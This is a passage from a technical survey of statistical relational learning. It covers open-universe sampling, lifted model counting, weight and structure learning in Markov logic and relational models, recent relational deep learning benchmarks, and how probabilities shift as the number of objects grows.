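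The main example is an aircraft that produces a characteristic flash on radar. A helicopter has a short or long rotor, and a plane has none. The probability of a flash is 0.9 for a short rotor, 0.6 for a long one and 0.1 for a plane. Suppose that 20% of aircraft are helicopters and that the current world contains a plane. Before the sampler can switch to a helicopter, it must draw a rotor length. Each world's weight is divided by its number of unobserved variables. If the sampler draws a short rotor, the helicopter world has two, aircraft type and rotor length, so its weight is 0.2 × 0.9 / 2 = 0.09. The plane world has only aircraft type, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.08. The sampler therefore switches to the helicopter with probability 0.09/0.17, or about 0.53.

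A sampler that chose a rotor length before changing an aircraft's type from plane to helicopter would get stuck, because a plane's rotor length can only be "none", which is impossible for a helicopter. In a test with several aircraft and radar blips, Arora and colleagues' program found the right probability in less than a second, while the older BLOG program was not close after 30 seconds. On a medical network with 37 variables, the new program's estimates varied less after two seconds than the older program's did after 40. Compiling the model into faster code accounted for some of this gain, and for all of the improvement on an urn problem with continuous weights.

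The program changes the number of objects through "birth" and "death" moves, which add or remove an aircraft without blips. If a typical aircraft produced a million blips, the program would almost always reject a new aircraft with none, even if it could assign blips to that aircraft later. The program therefore ignores the probabilities of the blips during an initial phase.

Russell reported in his overview that compiled code had made BLOG more than 100 times faster in some experiments. He still considered general-purpose inference too slow for most real applications, which needed specially written proposals.

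### Counting worlds without grounding

Lifted inference computes probabilities for whole groups of interchangeable objects at once, without grounding each one. The main method is weighted first-order model counting, which adds up the weights of the possible worlds where a first-order sentence is true. If every world has weight 1, the sum is the number of those worlds.

Van den Broeck's *First-Order Model Counting in a Nutshell* begins with the rule that everyone under stress smokes. The rule excludes one of the four combinations of stress and smoking for each person, leaving three. People don't affect one another, so n people have 3ⁿ possible worlds, and a program can calculate this by counting the combinations for one person and raising that number to the power n.

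His next rule connects people. It is a hard rule that friends of smokers smoke:

∀x ∀y Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x, y) ⇒ Smokes(y)

Suppose we know which k of the n people smoke. No smoker can then count a non-smoker as a friend, which makes k(n − k) of the n² friendship variables false. The others can be true or false, so there are 2^(n² − k(n − k)) possible worlds. This number is the same for any choice of k smokers, and there are C(n, k) ways to choose them. The total number of worlds is therefore

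Σₖ C(n, k) × 2^(n² − k(n − k)), for k from 0 to n

For two people, the sum has three terms:

| Smokers | Ways to choose them | Worlds for each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| **All** | | | **48** |

Without the rule there would be 64 worlds. If the 48 that remain are equally probable, both people smoke with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 without the rule. The saving is small for two people but enormous for larger groups:

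| People | True-or-false variables | Combinations to check one by one | Terms in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 3 |
| 10 | 110 | about 1.3 × 10³³ | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | a number with over 300,000 digits | 1,001 |

Probabilities fit into the same sum. If each person smokes with probability p and each friendship exists with probability q, independently, the probability that the rule holds is

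Σₖ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(n − k) × (1 − q)^(k(n − k))

With two people and both probabilities at 0.5, this is 0.75, or 48 out of 64.

Markov logic also has uncertain rules, which the program must first turn into hard ones. Beame and colleagues describe a method that introduces a new predicate, R. The rule that smoking causes cancer, with weight 1.5, becomes a hard rule that for every person, either the original rule is true or R is true. The program gives R weight 1/(e^1.5 − 1), or about 0.287, when it is true and weight 1 when it is false. If a person violates the original rule, R must be true, which contributes a factor of 0.287. If the person satisfies it, R can be true or false, which contributes a factor of 1.287. The ratio between the two is 4.48, or e^1.5, as in Markov logic. The probability of a query is the weighted count of worlds where the query and the hard rules are true, divided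 by the weighted count of all worlds where the hard rules are true.

Rules with "there is" need another trick, a negative weight. To require that everyone has a friend, the program adds a predicate S that must be true of anyone who has a friend, and gives it weight 1 when true and −1 when false. For a person without friends, S can be true or false, so the two weights cancel. Only worlds where everyone has a friend contribute to the total.

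Lifted inference can be efficient even when no variables are independent. Van den Broeck's example is a shuffled deck of cards. The top card is a heart with probability 1/4, which rises to 13/51 if the bottom card is black. Each card's position depends on the positions of all the others, so the graph connects every pair of variables, and standard algorithms would build a table with 52⁵² rows. Because the cards are interchangeable, a first-order counter can calculate the answer in time polynomial in the number of cards.

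### Which rules allow fast counting

*Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment With Counting Quantifiers* (2020) defines an algorithm as domain-liftable if its running time is polynomial in the number of objects and in the number of bits needed to write the weights. Such an algorithm exists for every sentence with at most two logical variables, such as the smoking rule, which uses only x and y.

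Researchers then extended this result to rules about numbers. *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (Kuusisto and Lutz, 2018) added a rule that every object is related to exactly one other, as when each person has one employer. Later work allowed counting in general, such as a rule that each person has exactly three friends. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (2026) also covers modulo counting, which can express that each person has an even number of friends.

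Beame and colleagues proved that counting worlds is #P₁-hard for at least one three-variable sentence. The class #P₁ contains counting problems whose only input is a number n, written as n identical symbols. If that sentence had a polynomial-time algorithm, so would every problem in the class, which researchers consider unlikely. So there is probably no fast method that works for all three-variable sentences, though some of them may still be easy. The two-variable guarantee doesn't cover the rule that friends of friends are friends, because that rule has three variables.

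Even with two variables, the guarantee covers only increases in the number of objects. Beame and colleagues show that the problem is #P-complete if the sentence is also part of the input. A long set of rules may therefore be impractical for a hundred people even if a shorter, fixed set works for a million.

Ordering people by age also seems to need three variables, to express that if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z. Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*, instead build the order into the language as an axiom. They show that model counting is still polynomial for two-variable rules with counting and one such order. Their program also supports direct references to the next object in the order, or the one k places later, which makes some calculations exponentially faster. The method can be applied, for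 example, to a grid of cells with a fixed width and any length.

Kuang, Kůla and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* that two independent orders, such as age and income, make counting #P₁-hard. Counting remains polynomial if the rules use the complete order for age but use income only to specify who comes immediately after whom.

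A polynomial-time algorithm isn't always faster in practice. *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026) compares a lifted counter with one that grounds the rules first, using the same encoding of each problem. On a problem about sequences, the lifted counter took 0.076 seconds and the grounding counter took 41.2. On three other groups of problems, the grounding counter was faster at small and medium sizes. The lifted counter's time stayed almost constant as the problems grew. By 100 objects it was faster on all three, but only by small margins, such as 0.124 seconds against 0.170.

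### When evidence breaks the symmetry

The sum for the smoking rule works because only the number of smokers matters. Evidence about individuals can make it matter who smokes. If we learn that Anna smokes, the program can divide people into known smokers and everyone else, and count as before within each group. If Anna and Bob are the only people, 24 of the 48 worlds remain. Bob smokes in 16 of them, so the probability that he smokes is 2/3.

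Evidence about pairs of people is harder to handle. Suppose we learn instead that Anna counts Bob as a friend. Before, there were eight worlds where Anna was the only smoker and eight where Bob was. Now there are no worlds where only Anna smokes, because Bob would have to smoke too, and four where only Bob does. So the program must keep track of who smokes as well as how many people do. In a large network of recorded friendships, almost everyone may have a different set of friends, which leaves no groups of interchangeable people.

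In an example from Beame and colleagues, the sentence "some x has property R, some y has property T, and x is related to y" is easy to count if all facts of the same kind have the same weight, but the problem is #P-hard if each fact can have its own weight. This is a serious limitation because practical databases consist largely of facts about particular pairs.

Some patterns of evidence are still manageable. *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (2025) describes an algorithm for evidence about pairs of objects when the graph formed by those pairs has a small treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. In one test, the known friendships formed separate groups of three, and people could also have unknown friends outside their group. On a version of the smoking problem, the algorithm was much faster than three other model counters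 and scaled well to large numbers of people. The method would not help with a densely connected social network, which has a large treewidth.

### Bounds without a complete model

All these methods assume a complete probability model. In *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning*, Ge, Juba and colleagues (2026) instead combine incomplete axioms with partial observations and compute bounds on the answer without building a full model. Their method tests a possible answer by adding it to what is known and looking for a proof that no probability distribution could satisfy all of it.

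The proofs use the fact that a square is never negative. In Nilsson's example, the given probabilities imply that A and B are both true with probability 0.5. Let a be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and define b the same way for B. Then b − ab is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square and its average can't be negative. The average of b is P(B) and the average of ab is 0.5, so P(B) must be at least 0.5.

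For first-order rules, the method needs only the named objects and as many additional ones as there are variables in the most complex rule. It treats the additional objects as interchangeable, so expressions that differ only in the names of these objects share one unknown value. Ge and colleagues show that a proof of limited complexity exists for infinitely many objects exactly when one exists for this small set. Finding such a proof takes polynomial time if the complexity limit is fixed and all the quantities have known bounds. If the limit is low, the method may miss some contradictions, which makes the interval for the answer wider than necessary.

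## How are the models learned from data, and how well do they predict?

The algorithms for answering queries need a complete model, with both a structure and numerical parameters. In a directed model, these are the parents of each attribute and the probabilities. In Markov logic, they are the list of formulas and their weights. Experts can provide either part, or a program can learn it from data.

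### Counting in directed models

With complete data, learning a local distribution is a matter of counting. All objects of a class share the distribution, so they all contribute to the same counts:

P(value | parents' values) ≈ (cases with this value and these parents' values) / (cases with these parents' values)

Suppose a university database lists 400 registrations of able students in easy courses, and 360 of them ended in a top grade. The estimated probability of a top grade for such a registration is 360/400, or 0.9, regardless of which students or courses were involved. Getoor and colleagues showed in 1999 that such estimates make the observed database as probable as possible. Their program gets the counts from ordinary database queries, without building the ground network.

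Estimates from small counts can be unreliable. If only three able students took easy courses and all three got top grades, the estimated probability of a top grade is 1, which makes a lower grade impossible. The usual remedy is a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding imaginary cases to the data. With one imaginary top grade and one imaginary lower grade, the estimate becomes 4/5.

Counting doesn't work when a value is missing, such as a student's ability, which few universities record. Expectation maximization, a standard method for handling missing values, alternates between estimating them and recounting. Each round requires inference over the whole database, and Getoor and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for large databases with many missing values.

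*Human-aided Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks Learning from Relational Data* (Park and Laskey, 2018) applies the same method to multi-entity Bayesian networks. In one example, a database of four vehicles records which pairs met and which pairs communicated by radio. Of the six possible pairs, three met, and two of those communicated, so the probability of communication after a meeting is 2/3. One of the three pairs that did not meet communicated, so the probability without a meeting is 1/3. These estimates rely on the closed-world assumption, since the program assumes that any unrecorded meeting did not happen. Weight learning in Markov logic usually makes the same assumption.

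### Searching for the parents

To learn the structure, a program needs a score for each candidate and a way to search among them. Getoor and colleagues score a structure by its prior probability times the probability of the data under that structure, averaged over all possible parameter values. This averaging penalizes unnecessary parents.

Suppose there are 20 grades, 12 of them top grades, and we want to know whether grades depend on the difficulty of the course. If all parameter values are equally probable beforehand, n cases with k top grades have probability 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The following table compares two possible databases, each with ten grades from easy courses and ten from hard ones:

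| Top grades in easy courses | Top grades in hard courses | Probability without the parent | Probability with the parent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 in 2,645,370 | 1 in 145,200 | 18.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 in 2,645,370 | 1 in 5,336,100 | 0.5 |

In the first database, making difficulty a parent multiplies the score by 18. In the second, difficulty does not affect the grades, and adding it as a parent halves the score.

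The logarithm of the score is a sum with one term for each attribute and its parents. If the program changes the parents of Grade, it only has to recompute Grade's term. It can therefore test many small changes quickly, and it repeatedly makes the one that improves the score most. No efficient method is likely to find the best structure every time, because the problem is NP-hard even for ordinary Bayesian networks.

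Relational data are harder to learn from because there may be infinitely many candidate structures. For example, a person's genes could depend on those of their parents, their grandparents, and so on. Getoor and colleagues therefore give long chains of links a lower prior probability. Their program first considers dependencies within the same object, then moves outwards along the links. It rejects any structure that fails the test for cycles.

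On a database of about 11,000 films and 7,000 actors, the program found that the type of role depends on the actor's gender and the film's genre. On artificial family trees of up to 800 people, it usually recovered the structure that had generated the data. In a few runs it stopped at a wrong structure that no single change could improve, and the resulting model predicted new data poorly.

### Learning weights in Markov logic

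Weights are harder to learn because no simple count determines them. The learning algorithm starts with some weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the data more probable. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient:

∂ log P(x) / ∂wᵢ = nᵢ(x) − E[nᵢ]

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of true groundings of formula i in the data, and E[nᵢ] is its expected value under the current model. If the data contain more true groundings than expected, the formula's weight should go up.

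Suppose the only rule is that smoking causes cancer, and 93 of 100 people in the data satisfy it. With a weight of zero, the expected number is 75, so the gradient is 18 and the weight rises. With a weight of 3, the expected number is about 98, so the weight falls. The expected and observed numbers match at a weight of about 1.5.

This example is easy because the people don't affect one another. In general, computing E[nᵢ] requires inference over the whole ground network, and the algorithm must repeat it after every adjustment. When Richardson and Domingos used Gibbs sampling to estimate the expected counts for their university database, the samplers were still far from converging after 24 hours. They estimated that full training would take 20 to 400 days.

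They used pseudo-likelihood instead, which replaces the probability of the whole database with a product of simpler ones:

P*(x) = ∏ₗ P(xₗ | values of its neighbours in the data)

Each factor is the probability of one fact given the recorded values of its neighbours, so training does not require a sum over all possible worlds. Training took 16 minutes on average.

The drawback is that the weights are suited to predicting one fact when all its neighbours are known, a task that seldom arises. Suppose friends nearly always have the same smoking habits. During training, the recorded habits of a person's friends predict that person's habits well, so inaccurate weights on the other rules do little to worsen the predictions. If a later query concerns a group in which nobody's habits are known, the answer depends on those other rules.

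### Learning the formulas

Early programs for learning formulas built them one predicate at a time. *Learning Markov Logic Network Structure via Hypergraph Lifting* (Kok and Domingos, 2009) describes one such method, a beam search that starts with the shortest formulas, extends each in every possible way, and keeps the few with the best scores. This search can miss a useful long formula if none of its shorter versions improves the score.

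Kok and Domingos's method begins with chains of facts in the data. Suppose a professor advises a student, the student is a teaching assistant for a course, and the professor teaches that course. Replacing the names of the professor, student and course with variables gives a candidate pattern. The program turns this pattern into formulas, including some with negated predicates, and keeps a formula only if it scores better than every shorter formula within it that was already kept.

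A large database has too many chains to check, so the program first groups objects that take part in similar relations, then looks for chains between these clusters. The clusters might be professors, students and courses. The score is a version of pseudo-likelihood that gives every predicate equal influence, however many groundings it has, and penalizes long formulas.

Kok and Domingos compared their program with beam search and with BUSL, which also uses chains but only very short ones. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Precision is the share of proposed facts that are true, and recall is the share of true facts that a method proposes.

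| Data | Chains between clusters | BUSL | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| University department | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Citations (Cora) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On the citation data, the new method took about 15 hours and beam search about 66. Without the clusters, the new method scored even higher, 0.91, but took 247 days of computing time.

Beam search had done much better on the last two datasets in an earlier paper, and Kok and Domingos give two reasons. The earlier test gave the program every other fact when it predicted one, which is the situation pseudo-likelihood trains for. The earlier program also had hand-written guidance about which formulas to consider.

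### Do links improve prediction? An experiment from 2001

Getoor and colleagues tested whether a model of the links between documents helps to classify them. One dataset had about 4,000 machine learning papers on seven topics, with 6,000 citations. The other had about 4,000 web pages of five types from computer science departments, with 10,000 links. The baseline used only the words in each document. The other models added existence uncertainty or reference uncertainty about the links, and the researchers fixed the dependencies by hand. The table gives the percentage of documents that each model classified correctly:

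| Model | Papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 75 | 74 |
| Reference uncertainty, cited document | 79 | 77 |
| Reference uncertainty, citing document | 81 | 78 |
| Existence uncertainty | 85 | 82 |

One paper contained words such as "rule", "decision" and "tree", and the baseline assigned it to Rule Learning with probability 0.96. But 17 of the papers that cited it were on Theory, more than on any other topic. The model with existence uncertainty gave Theory, the correct topic, a probability of 0.99.

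The experiment is good evidence that links carry information about topics. It doesn't show that a probabilistic relational model is the best way to use the links, because the only baseline ignored them.

### Who advises whom? An experiment from 2006

Richardson and Domingos compared Markov logic with logic alone and probability alone. The task was to predict who advises whom in the computer science department described earlier, using the 96 rules from the four volunteers. They divided the database into five research areas and tested on each area after training on the other four. On average, an area had 521 true facts out of 58,457 possible ones. In a harder version of the task, they also withheld who was a student and who was a professor.

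Logic alone gives no probabilities, and the volunteers' rules contradicted one another. The researchers therefore took the possible worlds that satisfy as many ground formulas as possible, and used the share of those worlds in which one person advises the other. For probability alone, they summarized the relations in a single table, with columns such as the number of papers two people had written together. They then trained a Bayesian network and a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the columns as independent once the answer is known. CLAUDIEN, a program that learns logical rules, provided further rules. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve:

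| System | Other facts known | Student and professor status hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' rules, Markov logic | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| Volunteers' rules, logic alone | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Learned rules, Markov logic | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Learned rules, logic alone | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| Volunteers' and refined rules, Markov logic | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Volunteers' and refined rules, logic alone | 0.084 | 0.044 |
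| Naive Bayes | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both systems use the same rules. Learned weights more than tripled the score. But with the table's other two rule sets, Markov logic did worse than logic alone, so its success depended on the rules that people had written. The comparison with probability alone is less fair because naive Bayes and the Bayesian network had no access to those rules.

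Even the best score is low. Richardson and Domingos attribute this partly to the database, which identified only a minority of the advisors. Some of the confident errors involved students who had written many papers with an advisor and then graduated or changed advisors.

### Building a model by hand or with a tool, 2018

Park and Laskey tested whether a learning tool speeds up the construction of a multi-entity Bayesian network. Six people without experience of the method each built a model to predict the cost of heating steel slabs in a simulated factory. Three used the earlier manual process, and three used a tool that converts a relational database into MFrags and learns the local distributions, though users still have to decide which variables influence which. Everyone took a short test beforehand, and the people who ranked first, third and fifth went to the manual group, giving it a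 slight advantage.

| Participant | Method | Time (hours:minutes) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | manual | 1:06 | 1735.3 |
| 2 | manual | 2:48 | 74.6 |
| 3 | manual | 2:21 | 114.8 |
| 4 | tool | 1:02 | 45.1 |
| 5 | tool | 0:58 | 45.1 |
| 6 | tool | 1:28 | 40.5 |

The average time was 2:05 by hand and 1:09 with the tool, including the extra lesson on how to use it. The average error was 641.5 by hand and 43.5 with the tool, but much of that difference comes from participant 1 in the manual group, who finished quickly with a very poor model. Without that participant, the manual group's average error is about 95 and its average time about 2:35, both still higher than with the tool.

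Three people per group is too few for a firm conclusion, and the task suited the tool. The participants knew that all the quantities were normally distributed, and the tool fits normal distributions by linear regression. Quantities in real factories are less likely to be normally distributed.

### Relational prediction in 2026

Most current work on prediction from databases uses neural networks. A graph neural network treats each row as a node and each link between rows as an edge, as in a relational skeleton. Each node starts with a list of numbers that encodes its row. Each layer of the network combines each node's numbers with its neighbours', using a function learned from data, so two layers bring in information from two links away.

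RelBench is a widely used collection of databases with prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a customer will stop buying or whether a clinical trial will succeed. The usual measure for yes-or-no tasks is AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100.

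Nguyen, Dwivedi and Gust (2026), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for Relational Deep Learning*, measured how much of this performance comes from the links. On eight tasks, a small neural network given only each object's own columns averaged 55.95. Adding the columns of linked rows, combined by a fixed rather than learned formula, raised the average to 73.65. A full graph neural network averaged 75.41. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from simply including related objects, which fits what Getoor and colleagues found in 2001.

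Pretrained models need no training on the new database. KumoRFM-2, for example, takes some labelled examples from the database as input and predicts the remaining cases. RDBLearn and TabPFN-Rel do this with models pretrained only on single tables. They first flatten the database into one table, adding columns for counts, averages and other summaries of the linked rows. These summaries are the aggregates used in probabilistic relational models, computed along every chain of links up to a set length.

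Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, compare these methods on both versions of RelBench. The regression tasks ask for a number, such as a product's sales, and lower errors are better:

| Method | Yes-or-no tasks, version 1 | Yes-or-no tasks, version 2 | Regression error, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, a program for single tables | 59.19 | 71.79 | 1.220 |
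| GraphSAGE, a graph neural network | 75.41 | 78.19 | 1.096 |
| KumoRFM-2 | 75.74 | 79.78 | 0.986 |
| RDBLearn | 75.25 | 80.64 | 1.066 |
| TabPFN-Rel | 76.70 | – | 1.051 |
| RelAgent, AI agents that train models for each task | 76.44 | – | 0.934 |

The leading methods score similarly on the yes-or-no tasks, and small differences between them mean little. Xu and colleagues developed RDBLearn themselves. A separate attempt to reproduce KumoRFM-2's result on version 1 gave 74.83. RelAgent has a clearer lead on regression.

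In *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), Hayler, Flöge and colleagues explain why published scores are hard to compare. Some methods use data from after the official cut-off date. On a motor racing database, enforcing the cut-off lowered one model's AUROC by more than ten points on both yes-or-no tasks. Many papers also compare a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one. When the researchers reran several methods under the same rules, TabPFN-Rel, which their company makes, ranked first among those with standard tuning. They disclose this conflict of interest. A pretrained relational model with its own tuning procedure did best overall. Two well-known graph neural networks each predicted less accurately on four of the 21 tasks than a rule that predicts a constant for each object based on its own history.

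### What each approach gives up

None of these RelBench comparisons includes Markov logic, probabilistic soft logic or a probabilistic relational model, so they don't test whether the neural methods predict better than those approaches. It would be reasonable to expect that they do on large databases with many numerical and text columns.

The older methods can learn from little data if people supply good rules, as in the university experiment. The RelBench tasks that Nguyen and colleagues used have between about 5,000 and 5.5 million training examples. Pretrained models need fewer examples from the new database, but they must first be trained on a lot of other data.

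Rules are also easier to inspect. Even the small networks in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had between 160,000 and 4.4 million parameters, which a person can't read as statements about customers or trials. Flattened tables fall in between, since each added column comes from a readable database query. Xu and colleagues gave the queries to an AI agent and asked for better ones. After they removed two suggestions that used future data, the new columns raised RDBLearn's average AUROC on 12 tasks from 76.0 to 78.4.

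However, flattening loses information. Suppose two customers each placed two orders. The first ordered ten items at $1 each and one at $10, and the second ordered one item at $1 and ten at $10 each. Both have the same average price and average quantity per order, but the first spent $20 and the second $101. In tests by Xu and colleagues, RDBLearn's summaries did not directly capture this kind of interaction between columns.

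The neural models' biggest disadvantage is that they don't define a joint distribution. Statistical relational methods define a joint probability distribution over all possible networks, as *Estimating Aggregate Properties In Relational Networks With Unobserved Data* (2020) explains. The RelBench models predict one chosen column, usually for one object at a time. In the earlier example, two friends' smoking habits match with probability 3/4. Separate predictions correctly give each friend a 1/2 probability of smoking. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/4 that both smoke, but the correct probability is 3/8. A joint model can also work in reverse, using people's habits to predict who their friends are, without new training.

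Neural Markov logic networks still define a joint distribution, but without readable rules. *Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2019) introduced them and tested them on filling gaps in knowledge bases and on generating small molecules, whose atoms and bonds have to fit together.

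## Do the probabilities still hold when the number of objects changes?

Templates work for any number of objects, so one can train a model on a town of 1,000 people and apply it to a city of a million. The parameters stay the same, but the probabilities may change. In some models, adding unobserved people can change the answer to a question about someone else.

### The dispute of 2015

In his 2015 article, Russell objected to Markov logic on the grounds that weights trained in one situation do not carry over to situations with different numbers of objects, and that adding irrelevant objects can change a prediction "to an arbitrary extent". In his view, open-universe models avoid this because they describe the existence of objects separately from their properties and allow for unobserved objects.

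Pedro Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik replied in a letter to Communications of the ACM, which had published the article. They argued that Markov logic can express every first-order Bayesian network, so it cannot have a problem that those networks avoid. They also thought Russell had underrated the field's algorithms for inference and learning. In his printed response, Russell defended his caution about algorithms, arguing that the general versions of inference and learning include the halting problem, which no program can solve. He did not return to the number of objects.

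The letter's argument has a gap. If Markov logic can express every directed model, then some Markov logic models are as stable as the directed ones, but others may not be.

### The same town in three models

Suppose a Markov logic network has one formula, Epidemic ∧ Ill(x), with weight 1. A town has n people, and nobody has examined any of them. If there is an epidemic, each person contributes a factor of 1 + e, because the formula is true if the person is ill and false if not. Without an epidemic, the factor is 2. Therefore

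P(Epidemic) = 1 / (1 + (2/(1 + e))ⁿ)

With one person, the probability of an epidemic is 0.65. That person has a 73% chance of being ill in an epidemic and a 50% chance otherwise. A directed model with an arrow from Epidemic to each Ill(x) can use these three numbers, and for one person it gives the same distribution.

In another directed model, the arrows run the other way. Each person is ill with probability 0.5, and each ill person calls the health office with probability 0.3. The office issues a warning if anyone calls. This is a noisy-or, so the probability of a warning for n people is 1 − 0.85ⁿ.

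| People | Epidemic, Markov logic | Epidemic as parent | Warning as noisy-or child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The Markov logic column supports Russell. Adding nine more unexamined people raises the probability of an epidemic to nearly 1, although they provide no evidence of one. If the weight were −1, having ten people would instead lower the probability to 0.02.

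The second column stays constant because a directed model is locally normalized, so an unobserved variable has no effect on its parents. A modeller can get the same result in Markov logic by using locally normalized weights. So the letter is right that Markov logic can express a stable model. But the modeller has to choose these weights, and ordinary weight learning doesn't guarantee them.

The last column shows that directed models can also depend on the number of objects. Here the increase is reasonable, since a larger town has more people who might call. The increase would be a mistake if the office issued a warning only when a certain share of the town called.

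The usual smoking example has the same problem as the epidemic. With the rules that smoking causes cancer (weight 1.5) and that friends have similar smoking habits (weight 1.1), Anna smokes with probability 0.38 if she is the only person. Adding one person, with all friendships unknown, lowers this to 0.34, and adding nine lowers it to 0.008. The two rules favour worlds without smokers, and the effect grows with each person added. If we know that none of the nine is friends with Anna, her probability of smoking stays at 0.38.

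Markov logic can reproduce a finite Bayesian network for any one domain size, but the weights may have to change with the size, so the word "subsumes" also needs a qualification. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (Koponen, 2025) gives the example of a directed model in which each of n objects has a property with probability 1/√n, or any other negative power of n. No fixed set of weights on formulas without quantifiers matches this model once the domain is large enough.

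### Projective models

A model is projective if adding objects never changes the joint distribution for the objects already there. Jaeger and Schulte (2018) adapted this idea from statistics in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*. Their definition requires the distribution for m objects to equal the one obtained from any larger domain by summing over everything that involves the other objects. It also requires the model to treat all objects alike.

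*The generalised distribution semantics and projective families of distributions* (2022) gives an example of a projective program, in which each person smokes with probability 0.3 regardless of how many people there are. A model in which any two people are friends with a fixed probability is also projective. If that probability is 0.01, a person has about 10 friends in a town of 1,000 and about 10,000 in a city of a million. To keep the number of friends realistic, the probability has to fall as the population grows, and then the model is not projective.

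Jaeger and Schulte give a condition for each of three languages that guarantees a projective model:

- A directed model must not use combining rules.
- In a ProbLog program, every variable in a rule's conditions must also appear in its conclusion.
- In Markov logic, all the predicates in a formula must contain exactly the same variables.

For example, the ProbLog rule that a person calls if the alarm rings and they hear it satisfies the condition. The rule that a person is at risk if some friend is ill does not satisfy it, because the friend could be anyone in the domain. The condition for Markov logic is even stricter. It makes Anna's smoking independent of her friendship with Bob, so it excludes the rule that friends have similar habits. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the locally normalized version of the epidemic model violates the third one and is still projective.

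A program can answer a query in a projective model by grounding the templates only for the objects mentioned in the query and the evidence. This also helps when nobody knows how large the domain is, as with a person's social network.

Projectivity can also justify learning from part of a population, but only if the sample is suitable. Jaeger and Schulte's analysis assumes that researchers select people at random and record all the relations among them. Many real samples are instead collected by following links from one person to the next, which makes well-connected people more likely to appear.

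Even a random sample can give the wrong parameters if the model uses the same parameter for two purposes. In an example adapted from Jaeger and Schulte, θ is both the probability that a person smokes and the probability that one person knows another. Suppose that half of 100 people smoke and nobody knows anybody. The best value of θ for the whole population is 1/202, while random pairs of people give 1/6, because smoking accounts for a larger share of the variables in a small sample. With separate parameters, the whole population and the random pairs both give 1/2 for smoking and 0 for knowing someone.

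### Scaling the weights

In 2014, David Poole and colleagues analysed what happens to Markov logic and a related directed language as the population grows. According to Weitkämper's *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks* (2021), Poole's group identified a small class of formulas for which the probabilities eventually stop depending on the weights. Mittal and colleagues extended and partly corrected this analysis in 2019. In the epidemic formula, only the sign of the weight matters as the population grows without limit. Even with a weight of 0.1, a hundred unexamined people raise the probability of an epidemic to 0.994.

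Mittal and colleagues proposed dividing each weight by a number that grows with the domain. For each predicate in a formula, one counts how many groundings of the formula a single grounding of that predicate can appear in, and then divides the weight by the largest of these counts. Epidemic appears in n groundings and each Ill(x) in one, so the weight becomes 1/n:

| People | P(epidemic), original | P(epidemic), scaled | P(ill, if epidemic), original | P(ill, if epidemic), scaled |
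|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| without limit | 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Scaling the weights keeps the probability of an epidemic nearly constant as the number of people grows, but an epidemic soon has almost no effect on whether a given person is ill. With the original weights, an epidemic keeps its effect on each person, but its probability changes as people are added.

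Weitkämper proved that even in scaled models, a probability can approach a limit that doesn't depend on the weight. Under the rule P ⇒ R(x), for instance, this happens to the probability of R(x) with or without scaling. Scaling divides a formula's weight by the same number for every predicate in it, but the predicates can need different divisors. In P ∧ Q(x) ∧ R(x, y) with n objects, P appears in n² groundings of the formula, each Q(x) in n, and each R(x, y) in one. Dividing the weight by n² suits P but makes the formula's influence on Q(x) vanish as n grows.

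Weitkämper instead scales a directed model, relational logistic regression, in which a variable's probability depends on the weighted number of true conditions. Each variable has its own local distribution, so its weights can be scaled separately. After scaling, the probability depends on the proportion of true conditions instead of their number. Weitkämper shows that the limits of the probabilities as the domain grows depend on the weights in a transparent way, and gives an algorithm to compute them. For a large domain, these limits approximate the probabilities well and take no longer to compute as the domain grows.

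Another proposal, from Jain and colleagues in 2010, is to learn from data how each weight should change with the size of the domain. Jaeger and Schulte show that no such adjustment can work for every model. Suppose the only formula is Popular(x) ∧ Knows(x, y), with weight 1, where x and y can be the same person. We learn that Anna and Bob don't know each other or themselves. If they are the only people, Anna is popular with probability 0.5 whatever the weight. With one more person in the domain, the probability is 0.65, and with ten more it is 0.998. No weight in the two-person model can reproduce these higher probabilities.

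### What happens in very large domains

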